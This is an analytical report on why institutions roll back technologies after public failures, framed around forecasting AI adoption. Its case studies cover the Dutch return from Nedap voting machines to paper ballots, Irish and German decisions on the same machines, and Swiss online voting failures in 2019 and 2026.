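# When Institutions Roll Back Technology After Visible Failures

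## What counts as a rollback and what might predict one

A technology rollback is an institution's decision to stop using a technology it had adopted and return to an earlier or simpler method. Institutions with the same technology often decide differently. Chicago's felony bail court stopped holding hearings by video in 2008, while US immigration courts still hold hundreds of thousands of them.

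Institutions usually consider rolling back a technology after a visible failure, meaning a harm, error or proven flaw in a working system that becomes known outside the institution using it. Anyone forecasting how fast artificial intelligence will spread through courts, hospitals and government offices has to make an assumption about what happens after the first bad failures, and older technologies are the obvious source of evidence.

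There is little research on how public programmes and technologies end. In *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977), DeLeon attributed the shortage of work on ending public programmes to the act being "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult". In 2023, Koretsky and Stegmaier still called the question of how technologies decline "fairly novel" in *Technologies in Decline*, which they edited with two colleagues. They explained this by an "innovation bias" among scholars, who mostly study how new things arrive.

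### Six outcomes

An institution whose technology has failed in public has more choices than keeping it or scrapping it.

| Outcome | What the institution does | Does it count as "cancelled"? |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Keeps using the technology, or uses it more | No |
| Repair | Changes the system or the rules around it while it stays in use | No |
| Narrowing | Keeps it for fewer people, tasks or decisions | No |
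| Pause | Suspends it, with a stated end date or a stated condition for resuming | Depends on the day of the count |
| Rollback | Stops using it and goes back to an earlier or simpler method | Yes |
| Return | Re-adopts it after withdrawal, in the same or a revised form | Yes, although it is back in use |

Published tallies of cancelled systems leave out a lot, including cases where a technology's use was narrowed. The Stockholm Convention, for example, bans the insecticide DDT in farming worldwide but still allows it against disease-carrying insects (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014, *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*), so classifying DDT as either "cancelled" or "not cancelled" would be misleading.

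A count of rollbacks also depends on its date, because governments can reverse their decisions. Stegmaier, Visser and Kuhlmann (2021) report in *The incandescent light bulb phase-out* that German governments revised binding decisions on nuclear power several times within a decade. They think it is close to impossible to predict how many reversals a technology will go through before it is finally gone. Koretsky and Stegmaier's book uses the term "zombie technology" for technologies that strong interests push back into use, with coal power as the example.

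The article *The Dynamics of Policy Change* argues that most policies that end are replaced by another policy, which the literature calls policy succession. Suppose a county drops its risk score (a number or category, computed from data about a person, that estimates the chance of a future event) and buys another vendor's score the next month. A tally would count this as a cancellation, but it is not a rollback by the definition above, because the county never returned to a simpler method.

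Researchers who measure how often government agencies end have already run into this problem. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies of why some public bodies survive and others do not. Where the studies gave figures, the share of bodies that ended ranged from 37% to 75%, and the yearly rate from 0.4% to 3.1%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers defined an ending. Some counted only outright abolition, others included mergers, and a few included name changes. The study with the strictest definition had the lowest yearly rate and the one with the loosest had the highest, but the studies also covered different sets of agencies, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. Similar shares can also mislead when they cover different lengths of time. Two studies found that 75% and 72% of their agencies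 had ended, but the yearly rates were 1.0% and 3.1%.

Kuipers and colleagues propose dropping the language of life and death and recording each "transition" (a merger, a split, a new parent ministry, an abolition) as its own event. The same practice makes sense for technologies. A researcher who records narrowings and pauses separately can combine them into yes or no later, but can't recover those distinctions from a yes-or-no record.

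### One site, one jurisdiction, one sector

The outcomes also mean different things at different scales. A single hospital or courthouse can roll a technology back, and so can a jurisdiction or a firm, as when a country changes how it votes or a company withdraws a product from every city it serves. Across a whole sector, such as all hospitals in the United States, use of a technology can rise or fall.

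At the sector level, the event to watch for is usually a slowdown, meaning a fall in the growth of use across the sector. The number of rollbacks can be a poor guide to the size of a slowdown. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a diagnostic tool and 400 more adopt it each year. The tool fails badly at one hospital, newspapers cover the failure for weeks, and 30 hospitals drop it. If 400 others still adopt it that year, the sector gains 370 users, only slightly fewer than usual. If instead no hospital drops the tool but only 100 adopt it, growth falls by three quarters without a single rollback.

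Forecasters of AI deployment nearly always care about the sector, but most of the evidence concerns individual sites, or at best jurisdictions, because that is where people make and record decisions. In his own chapter of *Technologies in Decline*, Stegmaier distinguishes "discontinuation", an exit that people actively pursue, from "destabilisation", a weakening that nobody in particular directs. Rollbacks are discontinuations. A sector slowdown can be either, and a destabilisation may leave no decision for historians to find because many purchasing committees each postponed the matter.

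A single order can sometimes decide whether a whole sector keeps a technology. The European Union's phase-out of incandescent light bulbs, which began in 2009, bound every manufacturer and member state. But that took a regulator with authority over the whole market, which a single hospital that switches off an alarm doesn't have.

### Why leaving gets harder

Path dependence is the standard explanation for why institutions keep what they have. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines it narrowly as a process in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder.

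He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises to two in three, and a second red raises it to three in four. The share of red settles as the draws continue. Once the urn holds 100 balls, one more draw can shift the share by less than a percentage point. If the process is run again, the share will probably settle somewhere else. Chance in the early draws determines where it settles, and nobody can predict that beforehand.

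Real technologies behave like the urn under certain conditions, and Pierson takes four of them from the economist Brian Arthur. Set-up costs are large, so the cost per use falls as use grows. People get better at using the system with practice. The system becomes more valuable as others adopt it and build things that connect to it. And people bet on whichever option they expect others to choose, which helps make the expectation come true. Pierson stresses that these conditions concern a technology together with the social activity around it, which partly explains how one court can give up video hearings while others build their whole caseload on them.

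The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that lock-in to a knowably inferior option should be rare, because investors who spot a better one can profit by backing it. Pierson grants that the argument has merit for firms choosing technologies but argues that it applies poorly to public institutions. A court doesn't compete for defendants, and its performance is hard to measure. Politicians also have short time horizons, and the rules for changing a policy tend to favour the status quo. If he is right, a company with paying customers should abandon a failing technology sooner than a public agency would, and an early failure should do more damage to a technology than an equally bad one ten years later.

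Path dependence explains why institutions stay with a technology much better than it explains why some leave. Stegmaier and colleagues argue in their 2014 chapter that people's view of the problem has to change before any exit; until then, calls for action seem futile and have no effect. The light bulb became a candidate for abolition only once a coalition of campaigners, officials and manufacturers had come to see it as a waste of energy. The 2021 study of the same case adds that no shock set this off. The theory that disasters drive technologies out fits nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima reasonably well, but it doesn't fit light bulbs. A visible failure can change people's view of a problem, but it doesn't always do so, and their view can change without one.

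### Six questions to ask of any failure

The literature on endings suggests six things to find out about an institution whose technology has just failed in public:

1. Is there a fallback, meaning a method the institution can use at once if it switches the technology off?
2. Who can order a stop?
3. Whom did the failure harm, and can they organise?
4. Did anyone measure the harm?
5. Can a court or an auditor force disclosure?
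6. What does leaving cost?

These are possible predictors. Most of the research behind them concerns agencies, policies and industrial products, and researchers still have to show that the predictors hold for a court's software.

The evidence on fallbacks comes mostly from exits that lacked one. When the EU ban on incandescent bulbs took effect, the energy-saving lamps on sale were slow to light up and contained mercury, and LED lamps became a practical substitute only years later. Germany decided to leave nuclear power before it had a grid that could carry large amounts of renewable electricity across the country. The lack of an alternative slowed both exits but did not stop them. The EU began with 100-watt bulbs and lowered the limit in steps until September 2012, partly to give the replacements time to mature. An institution that must act within days can't do that, so the absence of a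 fallback probably matters more on a hospital ward than it did in the lighting industry.

Leaving a technology costs something even when a fallback exists. An institution is held in place by the new spending it would need before the alternative worked as well, such as retraining, new contracts and staff to replace those it let go. Pierson dislikes calling these "sunk costs", because economists use that phrase for past spending that ought not to affect the present choice. An institution that has dismissed the clerks who used to do the work has both lost its fallback and raised its cost of leaving. Stegmaier and colleagues add "aftercare", the work that remains once the system is off, with nuclear waste as the extreme case. The evidence that Kuipers and colleagues collected on whether budget cuts speed up endings is mixed. One of their twelve studies found that American agencies were less likely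 to end in years of deficit, and attributed this to the short-term cost of ending an agency. Another tested that claim and found no effect.

The same review is more helpful on who can order a stop. It reports that agencies founded by statute tend to outlive those founded by executive order, and that political turnover shortens an agency's life, especially when the newcomers oppose the people who created it. If technology follows the same pattern, rollback would be more likely where one official can order it without a vote, and more likely still where that official did not buy the system. This is only an analogy, but it is easy to check in each case.

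The question about organising comes from Pierson's discussion of collective action. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but a defendant can't take the case to a court with better equipment. The defendant can only try to get the rule changed, which would benefit everyone it covers, including those who did nothing to help. So most people wait for others to act, and the few who might start a campaign face a heavy burden before it can sustain itself. People who were harmed one at a time and don't know of each other are badly placed to organise. Pressure for a rollback can also come from industry. Europe's lamp manufacturers considered proposing a phase-out of their own product before any regulation existed, while ordinary citizens mobilised only after the decision, to oppose it. Stegmaier and colleagues regard the low resistance in that case as exceptional.

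Measurement matters because public institutions have nothing like a market price to show how well they are doing. Their performance is often hard to observe, tracing a bad result to its cause is harder, and mistaken beliefs can last for years. DeLeon thought agencies would end their own deficient programmes only if they had sufficient internal incentives to evaluate them. In a later paper, *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination* (1982), he listed cost, inefficiency and ideology as the reasons for ending programmes and judged ideology the most important, even as formal evaluation was becoming more critical. *The Never-Ending Drug War* (2012) reports that in earlier case studies, rational and economic argument alone failed to persuade politicians to end existing policies. Good measurement of harm is therefore unlikely to be enough to bring about a rollback, but it may still turn a run of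 complaints into a problem that officials recognise.

Forced disclosure has the least support of the six, and the case for it is an inference. If agencies have little reason to examine themselves, and if, as Pierson argues, those with authority can use it to entrench their position until conflict is barely visible, then an outsider with the legal power to demand records should make a difference. Only the cases can show whether courts and auditors do so in practice.

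### How the cases were chosen

This report compares nine cases or matched groups of cases, from voting machines to generative AI. Where possible, we chose cases that contrast an institution that withdrew a technology with one that kept, repaired or expanded something similar. These contrasts are useful for finding mechanisms. If two hospitals install much the same software and only one gets into trouble, the differences between the hospitals may help explain why.

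A hand-picked set of cases is useless for estimating how often failures end in rollback. Someone who picks five rollbacks and five entrenchments will find a rollback rate of one half, which reflects only their selection. The cases also lean towards failures that made the news, so they leave out systems that failed unnoticed and systems that institutions dropped without publicity. A base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases, has to start from a list drawn up without regard to how the cases ended. *Overlooked Yet Ongoing* (Brandsma, Pollex and Tobin, 2023) does this for European Union policies, using a dataset of more than 120,000, and says researchers had long overlooked the complete ending of policies because such datasets are difficult to assemble.

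## Voting machines in the Netherlands, Ireland and Germany

In 2006 Dutch voters cast about nine in ten votes on electronic voting machines from one company, Nedap. By June 2009 they were all using paper ballots and red pencils again. Official checks found no sign of tampering with the machines, but a small group of campaigners had shown that someone could change a result undetected, and that a person outside the polling station could sometimes work out how people voted.

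### How the machines spread

Dutch law first allowed voting machines in 1965. *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file"; Hermans and van Twist, 2007), the report of an official inquiry, describes their first use, in March 1966, when thirteen municipalities tried American mechanical machines. Nearly every machine recorded an abnormal number of blank votes. The machines were suited to American elections, which have many contests with few candidates in each, whereas a Dutch ballot has one contest and very long lists of candidates. The interior minister told parliament that the municipalities alone were responsible. By the 1970s, before most Dutch voters had ever used one, the machines had almost disappeared from polling stations.

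After the 1966 failure, the ministry asked TNO, a national institute for applied research, to help design a Dutch machine, and Nedap to build it. Nedap later took over the design as well. Neither the ministry nor the Electoral Council, which advises the government on elections, set any requirements for how the machine worked internally. Municipalities decided for themselves whether to buy. The machines appealed to them because they avoided a long hand count, needed fewer staff and delivered results soon after the polls closed. By the late 1990s, 95% of voters used the machines, according to *Netherlands* (2013), a case study by the US-based National Democratic Institute.

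Around 1990 the ministry realised that it had almost no rules for the machines, and it spent seven years writing some. It lacked the technical knowledge, so TNO, which also tested the machines, wrote the technical part. Nedap persuaded the ministry to leave the device that loaded the candidate lists out of the tests. The 1997 rules required a machine to survive a power cut or a failed component and to store each vote more than once. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) points out that the rules did not mention recounts and mostly concerned normal use rather than fraud. Both are computer scientists; Jacobs served on a government commission on voting, and Pieters worked for the ministry. In 1997 the responsible state secretary also turned down a paper record of each vote, reasoning that a machine's printed totals would match the votes people had cast.

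### Warnings that changed nothing

In 1998, Dutch members of parliament asked about recounts, and the ministry ordered a review from the consultancy Het Expertise Centrum. In May 1999 the consultancy reported that the software for adding up the votes sometimes made calculation errors and that only the supplier could see its source code. It recommended a certification procedure. The minister sent proposals to parliament and the parties initially supported them, but nobody acted on them.

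In March 2003 the Electoral Council wrote to the minister about mistakes in the same software during the elections of 2002 and 2003. In 2004, after doubts arose in Ireland about its Nedap machines, members of parliament asked about the Dutch ones. The minister answered that the Netherlands had always given reliability a lot of attention. In August 2005 the ministry dismissed another question about recounts.

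All these warnings went to a ministry that relied on Nedap and TNO for technical judgement. Most concerned software that voters never saw, and none came with proof that somebody could exploit a weakness. Outsiders couldn't easily supply that proof because Nedap owned the source code and freedom-of-information requests for it failed. Years without obvious trouble also made people less curious. For *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, Duenas-Cid (2024) interviewed campaigners, officials, researchers and journalists involved in the events of 2006 and 2007. One recalled that after ten years of smooth elections "everybody kind of nods off".

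### What the campaigners did in 2006

Amsterdam, one of the last cities to vote on paper, switched to machines in March 2006. Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known hacker and a founder of the first Dutch internet provider, came across one at a polling station there and didn't trust it. That summer Gonggrijp and other computer experts founded a group called "We do not trust voting computers".

The campaigners started with freedom-of-information requests. The city and the ministry released many documents, which the group put online. Sdu, the second supplier, whose touch-screen machines Amsterdam used, sued to have the documents taken down and lost, and the dispute brought more press coverage. The campaigners then bought two Nedap machines from a municipality and spent five weeks taking them apart. They could reconstruct the source code from the machine, so they no longer needed Nedap's permission to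 see it.

The campaigners showed their results on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election. EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* (2006), a report from an association of digital rights groups, describes how replacing two memory chips took less than five minutes. The machine could then count votes for one party as votes for another. Voters and election officials had almost no way to detect this, because the only record of the votes was the one made by the machine's own software. Anyone with brief access before an election could therefore alter the result, and the programme also showed that the machines were poorly guarded in storage. The campaigners made one machine play chess to prove that it was an ordinary computer that would run any software installed on it.

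They had also found that the machine's display gave off radio signals. An accented letter in one party's full name made the display switch to a different mode, which a receiver outside the polling station could detect.

### Why the campaign worked

Despite earlier warnings, the ministry had still been able to say that everything was fine. After the broadcast it had to explain how it knew the machines gave the right results, and it couldn't, because it had never seen the software. Duenas-Cid's interviewees describe a ministry full of lawyers, with nobody who could argue with the hackers on technical points. The election was also too soon for the ministry to wait.

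Jacobs and Pieters offer a further explanation, based on a distinction made by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have *confidence* in something when they rely on it without considering an alternative, and *trust* when they have weighed the risks and chosen it. Dutch voters had confidence in the machines because that was how one voted. The campaigners insisted on calling the machines computers and presented paper and electronic voting as fundamentally different. People then had to compare the two, and paper was clearly better at letting anyone check the count. This fits Stegmaier and colleagues' argument that people's view of a problem has to change before an exit becomes possible.

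Opinion changed mainly among experts and politicians. In surveys cited by Duenas-Cid, the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% in 2006 to 69% in 2010. But even in 2010, after the machines had gone, 47% of respondents still preferred them and 24% preferred paper. There were no identifiable victims who could have organised against the machines, but a few well-informed people who could attract press coverage and threaten legal action were enough to get them withdrawn.

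Critics of the machines could make a legal argument about secrecy that they could not make about fraud, because the Dutch constitution protects the secrecy of the vote but, as one interviewee put it, not the integrity of the count. The minister asked the Dutch intelligence service to test how far the machines' signals carried. On 30 October 2006 the interior ministry told parliament that a receiver tens of metres away could pick up the picture on an Sdu screen, and that Sdu had no quick fix (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2006). Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which made up about 10% of the machines in use and were spread across 35 municipalities. Nedap's machines stayed in use because they gave off less radiation, and leaving out accented letters solved most of the remaining problem.

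### From repair to withdrawal

The Dutch government first chose to repair Nedap's machines. Every machine got a wire seal and a chip that could not be rewritten, and 425 municipalities voted on Nedap machines on 22 November 2006. Afterwards, inspectors checked all 1,023 machines in 40 of those municipalities. Only five showed anything unexplained, and the national forensic institute found no sign of manipulation in those. In January 2007 the interior ministry concluded that the election had been reliable and kept the Nedap machines for the provincial elections in March.

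The checks could show that nobody had replaced the software, but they provided no way to verify the count. *Information about Recent Elections in the Netherlands*, by Electoral Council chairman Kummeling, describes a candidate in the municipality of Landerd who operated the voting machine at one polling station in 2006 and received far more votes there than anywhere else. The machine had kept no ballots to examine. A court acquitted the candidate for lack of proof, and the prosecutors appealed.

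Parliament had also asked for two commissions, one on past decisions and one on the future of elections. The first, the Hermans and van Twist commission, reported in April 2007 that the ministry had too little expertise, depended too much on suppliers and had ignored warning signs, including the one from Ireland. Ank Bijleveld-Schouten, the state secretary who had since taken over the issue, planned to fill the gaps in the 1997 rules. In July she still defended Nedap's approval, rejecting the campaigners' formal objection on every ground, according to the IT magazine Computable.

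The second commission, the Adviescommissie inrichting verkiezingsproces (Election Process Advisory Commission), published *Stemmen met vertrouwen* ("Voting with Confidence") on 27 September 2007. It preferred paper ballots in a polling station, because voters can see how they work and officials can count them again. The same day Bijleveld-Schouten told parliament that she would withdraw the 1997 rules. In her letter from the interior ministry, she explained that adequate rules would have had to cover how suppliers developed their machines as well as the machines themselves. The commission's advice meant that any such rules would be temporary, so she did not think that much work was sensible. The government might well have chosen to repair the system if the commission had not proposed an alternative to the machines.

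Four days later, on 1 October, the district court in Alkmaar annulled the approval of the Nedap machines, in a case the campaigners had brought. Libbenga (2007), in *La Hollande abandonne les machines à voter*, reported that the court did so because the ministry had not properly authorised the machines and at least one type had no certificate. The results of past elections stood. Duenas-Cid treats the secrecy problem as the legal basis for the whole withdrawal, which is right for the Sdu machines but seems too strong for Nedap's, because the court's reasons concerned the approval procedure.

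Bijleveld-Schouten signed the withdrawal on 17 October, and it took effect on 21 October. The order, *Intrekking Regeling voorwaarden en goedkeuring stemmachines 1997* (2007), also cancelled every approval the ministry had granted under the old rules. On the day the government gazette printed the order, two economists, Allers and Kooreman (2007), argued in *Stemmachines beïnvloeden verkiezingsuitkomst niet* that voting machines do not affect election results. This did not address the campaigners' complaint that nobody could check the results.

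Nedap appealed against the court's decision and complained to the ministry about the withdrawal of the rules, and lost both times. By then a win would have gained it little, because a court could at most restore an approval under the 1997 rules, and the ministry had since cancelled both the rules and the approvals. The rules were a ministerial regulation, so the state secretary could repeal them without a vote in parliament. She also had little of her own record to defend, because the municipalities had bought the machines and her predecessors had approved them. Both circumstances match the pattern that Kuipers and colleagues report for public agencies.

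### The decision for paper

The commission had not intended a return to hand counting, which it considered slow and prone to error. It proposed a "vote printer" and a separate counting machine. The voter would choose a candidate on the printer, check the printed vote and put it in the ballot box, and the second machine would count the printed votes. The cabinet agreed in principle in November 2007. But Bijleveld-Schouten (2007), in *Standpunt kabinet over rapport van de Adviescommissie inrichting verkiezingsproces*, warned that the printer would give off radio signals as the old machines did, and asked experts whether a better design could prevent this.

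A prototype printer with a thick metal shield weighed almost 100 kilograms. Officials would also have had to test thousands of printers individually, and some of the usual precautions, such as banning mobile phones and closing off adjacent rooms, made no sense in a public polling station. On 16 May 2008 the cabinet dropped the printer. The interior ministry told parliament that introducing it would prolong arguments about signals, which could undermine trust in the new method, so voting would in principle stay on paper for good. The cabinet still wanted poll workers to enter the paper votes into machines like Nedap's for counting. Parliament rejected that, and by the summer of 2008 the Netherlands had returned to hand counting. The regional water boards, which hold their own elections, also cancelled a planned internet vote that autumn after a security review.

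Paper was an unusually good fallback in the Netherlands. Dutch election law had always made paper the normal method and let municipalities choose machines as an exception, so once the approvals lapsed, paper applied everywhere without a new law. Some municipalities had also just tried the switch, including Amsterdam, which went back to pencils in November 2006 with three weeks' notice. The others had about twenty months to prepare, because the rules lapsed in October 2007 and the next national vote was the European election of June 2009. The ballot also suited paper because each voter makes a single choice, although the sheet can list over 600 candidates and is awkward to unfold and count.

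Municipalities bore most of the burden of giving up the machines, through longer counts and extra staff. Some municipal officials were angry and regarded the threat as theoretical. They had much less influence on this decision than on the purchase, because the ministry had the power to approve machines.

### Attempts to bring machines back

Municipalities kept asking for voting machines. In May 2013 the government set up a new commission, the Commissie onderzoek elektronisch stemmen in het stemlokaal (Commission on Electronic Voting in the Polling Station), which heard both Nedap and Gonggrijp. The vote printer and the vote counter came up for study again, and in 2015 cyberwar.nl reported that the government was again looking into electronic voting (*Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again*). About ten years after the campaign, Computer Weekly observed that each such attempt ran into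 legal requirements and political processes.

Better security makes a return to voting machines harder in one respect. The old machines could not detect tampering, so they never raised an alarm. A machine that can detect it may raise an alarm on election night, and skilled people would certainly try to break the machine and publish the results. Duenas-Cid reported in 2024 that the decision to use paper ballots still stood and that municipalities were still pressing to reverse it.

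### Ireland and Germany

Ireland had bought machines from the same supplier but stopped using them much earlier. After a critical report in 2004, the government decided not to use them in that year's European elections. Their use was still on hold in October 2006, when an Irish campaigner said the Dutch attack would work on the Irish system without significant changes. The government eventually scrapped the machines almost unused.

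In 2004 Ireland and the Netherlands had the same reason to doubt Nedap, but only Ireland acted. Irish voters still used paper, so Ireland could stop without changing how they voted, while the Dutch would have had to change how nearly everyone voted. Pierson's account of path dependence predicts this difference. But Ireland also had its machines officially examined, while the Dutch ministry relied on the supplier's assurances, and two countries are too few to separate these explanations.

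In Germany only some areas used Nedap machines. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that exchanged ideas with the Dutch campaigners, called for a ban in October 2006. On 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines in German elections had been unconstitutional, because ordinary citizens must be able to check the process without expert knowledge, and with these machines they could not. Under this standard even a secure machine fails if voters have to rely on a laboratory's certificate. The ruling is harder to get around than the one in Alkmaar, because a ministry can redo a faulty approval, while any future German system has to meet the constitutional test. A machine that gave voters a paper vote to check might pass.

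American states mostly kept voting machines and added paper records instead of going back to hand counting. In September 2006, a few weeks before the Dutch broadcast, researchers at Princeton University reported similar flaws in a widely used Diebold touch-screen machine. Election officials gradually replaced paperless machines with ones that leave a paper record, which voters can check and officials can use in a recount. By 2009 more than half of the states had passed laws requiring such a record. The Dutch commission had considered the same solution and rejected it, because the electronic and paper records can disagree and the law would then have to say which one counts. The long American ballot probably explains much of the difference, since counting so many contests by hand takes far more work than it does in the Netherlands, although voters may also find it harder to check a long printout.

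## Online voting in Switzerland, 2019 to 2026

Swiss cantons kept experimenting with online voting after the Dutch returned to paper, and have had two visible failures since. In 2019 researchers found flaws in the software, and for about four years nobody in Switzerland could vote online. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt received 2,048 online votes and could not open them. Unlike in 2019, people lost their votes, yet only Basel stopped online voting, and other cantons have since expanded it.

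Online voting in Switzerland has officially been a trial since 2004. Each canton decides whether to offer it, and the federal government must approve its use in federal votes. Its main users are Swiss citizens living abroad, whose postal ballots sometimes arrive late or not at all.

### The halt of 2019

Basel-Stadt had offered online voting to its citizens abroad since 2009 and to residents with disabilities since 2016. The canton's government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, reports in *Ratschlag betreffend die Finanzierung des E-Voting-Testbetriebs in den Jahren 2027–2036* (2025) that the cantonal parliament approved 5.9 million francs in 2017 to extend it step by step to every voter. The expansion required a public tender, which led to a new supplier, the state-owned Swiss Post. Basel-Stadt switched to Swiss Post's system in February 2019 and used it for a single vote.

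Swiss Post was already preparing a successor that would let auditors check the whole vote. In February 2019 it published the new system's source code and invited hackers to attack the system. On 12 March the Federal Chancellery, which supervises the trials, announced that researchers had found a significant flaw in the new system (*Media releases*, 2026). It said the flaw did not affect the older system, which four cantons were using, but on 29 March it announced that the older system would not be available for the May vote. Both systems had another flaw, in the check that voters make on their own votes, according to the Chancellery's latest risk assessment (Bundeskanzlei, 2026). Swiss Post withdrew the older system for good.

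Geneva, a pioneer of online voting, closed its own system in May 2019 because of its cost and the way it distributed risk, as Inside IT reported in *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026). That left Swiss Post as the only supplier, and it had permanently withdrawn its existing system. In June the Federal Council, the national government, gave up for the time being on making online voting a regular channel and ordered a redesign of the trials, pausing the programme until a better system existed.

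In Switzerland the code was public, and the first flaw came to light within weeks, whereas the Dutch campaigners had to buy voting machines and reconstruct the code before they could prove anything. A supplier that publishes its code will probably have more visible failures than one that keeps it secret, even if its software is better.

### The rules for the return

Federal rules that took effect on 1 July 2022 allow only systems in which both voters and auditors can check the vote, and experts hired by the federal government must examine each system first. Swiss Post has to keep its source code public and run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Online voting may cover at most 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's, but voters abroad and voters with disabilities don't count towards these limits. The cap limits how many votes a single failure can affect, though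 it doesn't make the system safer.

The first expert reports, in April 2022, found the new system much improved but still in need of substantial work. The experts finished their work in January 2023, and on 18 June Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau used the system in a federal vote. By 30 March 2026, Swiss Post had received 1,108 reports from outsiders, six of them of high severity, and had paid out €244,900. Its yearly public intrusion test in July 2026 had more than twice as many participants as the year before, and none of them got in (Inside IT, *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post*, 2026). They did report six weaknesses, none critical (Netzwoche, *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post*, 2026).

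A canton now needs two approvals to offer online voting: a licence from the Federal Council, which expires after a few years, and a separate authorisation from the Chancellery for every vote. The Chancellery can therefore stop online voting without banning it, by declining to authorise it for the next vote. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the state secretary had to repeal a regulation to remove voting machines that her predecessors had approved.

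### How voters and auditors check a vote

An online vote passes through the voter's device, the internet and a server, and an attacker could alter it at any of these points. Verifiability means that people can detect an alteration without having to trust the machines.

Each voter receives a card by post with a personal set of codes. According to the Präsidialdepartement des Kantons Basel-Stadt, which drafted the 2025 funding proposal, voters type a code from the card to begin and then choose their answers. The screen shows further codes, and if these match the ones printed on the card, the voter enters a confirmation code. If a virus on the voter's laptop changes a yes to a no, the code that comes back will be wrong, and the virus can't display the right one because it has no access to the card. This safeguard depends on voters comparing the codes and on the printing firms keeping them secret,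 so the federal experts examine those firms too.

The auditors check what happens after the votes arrive. The system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can tell whose is whose, decrypts them, and produces mathematical proofs that the decrypted votes match the ones that went in. In Basel an electoral committee then tests the whole vote with a separate program, the Verifier, which should show whether anyone added, removed or changed a vote. The 2019 flaws were in the cryptographic rules behind these checks. The flaws did not let anyone break into the system, but they mattered because the checks were the reason to trust the count. The German constitutional court would probably still object to the auditors' checks, since only specialists can follow the proofs.

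Both checks are there to expose manipulation, and neither helps if nobody can open the ballot box.

### What happened in Basel

Basel's officials needed PIN-protected USB sticks to decrypt the votes. On Friday 6 March 2026, two days before a federal vote, the canton warned the Chancellery that the decryption might fail. About 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online, and around 1,800 votes were already in the electronic ballot box. In its first statement the canton blamed the USB sticks and saw no sign of outside manipulation, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*.

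By Saturday evening every attempt to open the electronic ballot box had failed. Officials had tried three sticks, "all with the correct code", the government's spokesman told Swissinfo (*E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026). The people handling the sticks had done so many times before. The box ended up holding 2,048 votes, so some 250 people apparently voted online after the canton announced the problem. One voter abroad asked for replacement documents, but the canton told her it was too late. The canton delayed official publication of the result until 21 March, the last possible date, in case someone managed to open the box.

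The lost votes did not change the outcome because the federal results were clear and Basel had no cantonal proposals on the ballot that day. A Green member of parliament, Balthasar Glättli, pointed out that a very close result would have meant repeating the vote.

Within days the canton suspended its trial until 31 December 2026 and commissioned an outside investigation. The public prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry after digital crime specialists found indications of possible electoral fraud, as Swissinfo reported in *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026). This was only an initial suspicion, but it is hard to reconcile with the canton's first statement. By the end of November the canton had apparently not published the outside investigation's findings, so the public still had no explanation of why three sticks failed at once.

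On 17 March the cantonal government upheld a complaint from a voter living in Alsace and acknowledged that it had violated her political rights. She appealed to the Federal Supreme Court because she also wanted the government to address whether its officials had neglected their duty of care. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that the court declared the appeal inadmissible, since she had already obtained the finding she asked for. Because the government had conceded the violation, it did not have to explain in court how it happened.

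### Who took the blame

Cantonal and federal officials agreed that the fault lay in Basel's handling of the sticks and that Swiss Post's system was unaffected. Basel's rules, set out in the Staatskanzlei des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (December 2025), made the head of its online voting responsible for storing the hardware. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau reviewed their procedures and added safeguards. On 17 April the Chancellery authorised all three for the 14 June vote and said it considered a repeat very unlikely. Basel's outside investigators had not yet reported, and the Chancellery said it would study their results and ask the cantons for more if necessary, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting authorised in three cantons for July 14 vote* (2026). The month in that headline is wrong.

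The political scientist Michael Hermann rejected this division of blame, arguing that a voting system should make such human errors impossible. A member of Basel-Stadt's cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat, asked whether Basel was the only canton that relied on external hardware for decryption or whether the others had just been lucky.

These objections have some force. When votes can be opened only with a working stick, counting them depends on the stick as much as on the software. Federal experts had examined Basel's operating arrangements before the restart in 2023, so the canton's procedures were within their remit. The Bundeskanzlei's list of risks includes officials being unable to count votes because they have lost access to them. In the edition it issued after the Basel failure, the Bundeskanzlei did not include this risk among the five that need particular attention, and it judged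 that the situation had changed little since January.

The Chancellery also defended the trials by telling Swiss public television that the aim of a trial is to gain experience, so an incident like Basel's shows why the trials are necessary. This argument has some merit, but by the same reasoning almost any failure would be a reason to continue.

The 2019 and 2026 outcomes seem to have differed because of how many cantons shared the fault. In 2019 the fault was in software that all four of Swiss Post's cantons used, and they had no other supplier once Geneva had closed its own system. In 2026 officials could attribute the failure to one canton's procedure, and the other cantons only had to show that their own procedures were better.

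### Expansion elsewhere

Hermann predicted in March that the failure would set online voting back by years. Outside Basel it hasn't. Inside IT's account of the vote on 29 November 2026, together with its earlier report on Geneva, gives this picture:

| Canton | Online voting in November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Graubünden | 10,595 registered; 18.4% of votes cast online | Available in 48 of 100 municipalities from February 2027 |
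| Lucerne | Resumed in September, for voters abroad only | Six municipalities from 2028 |
| Neuchâtel | First use since 2019; 19,115 registered, 9,755 voted online | Plans to expand |
| St Gallen | 16,740 online votes in the federal ballot | Plans to expand |
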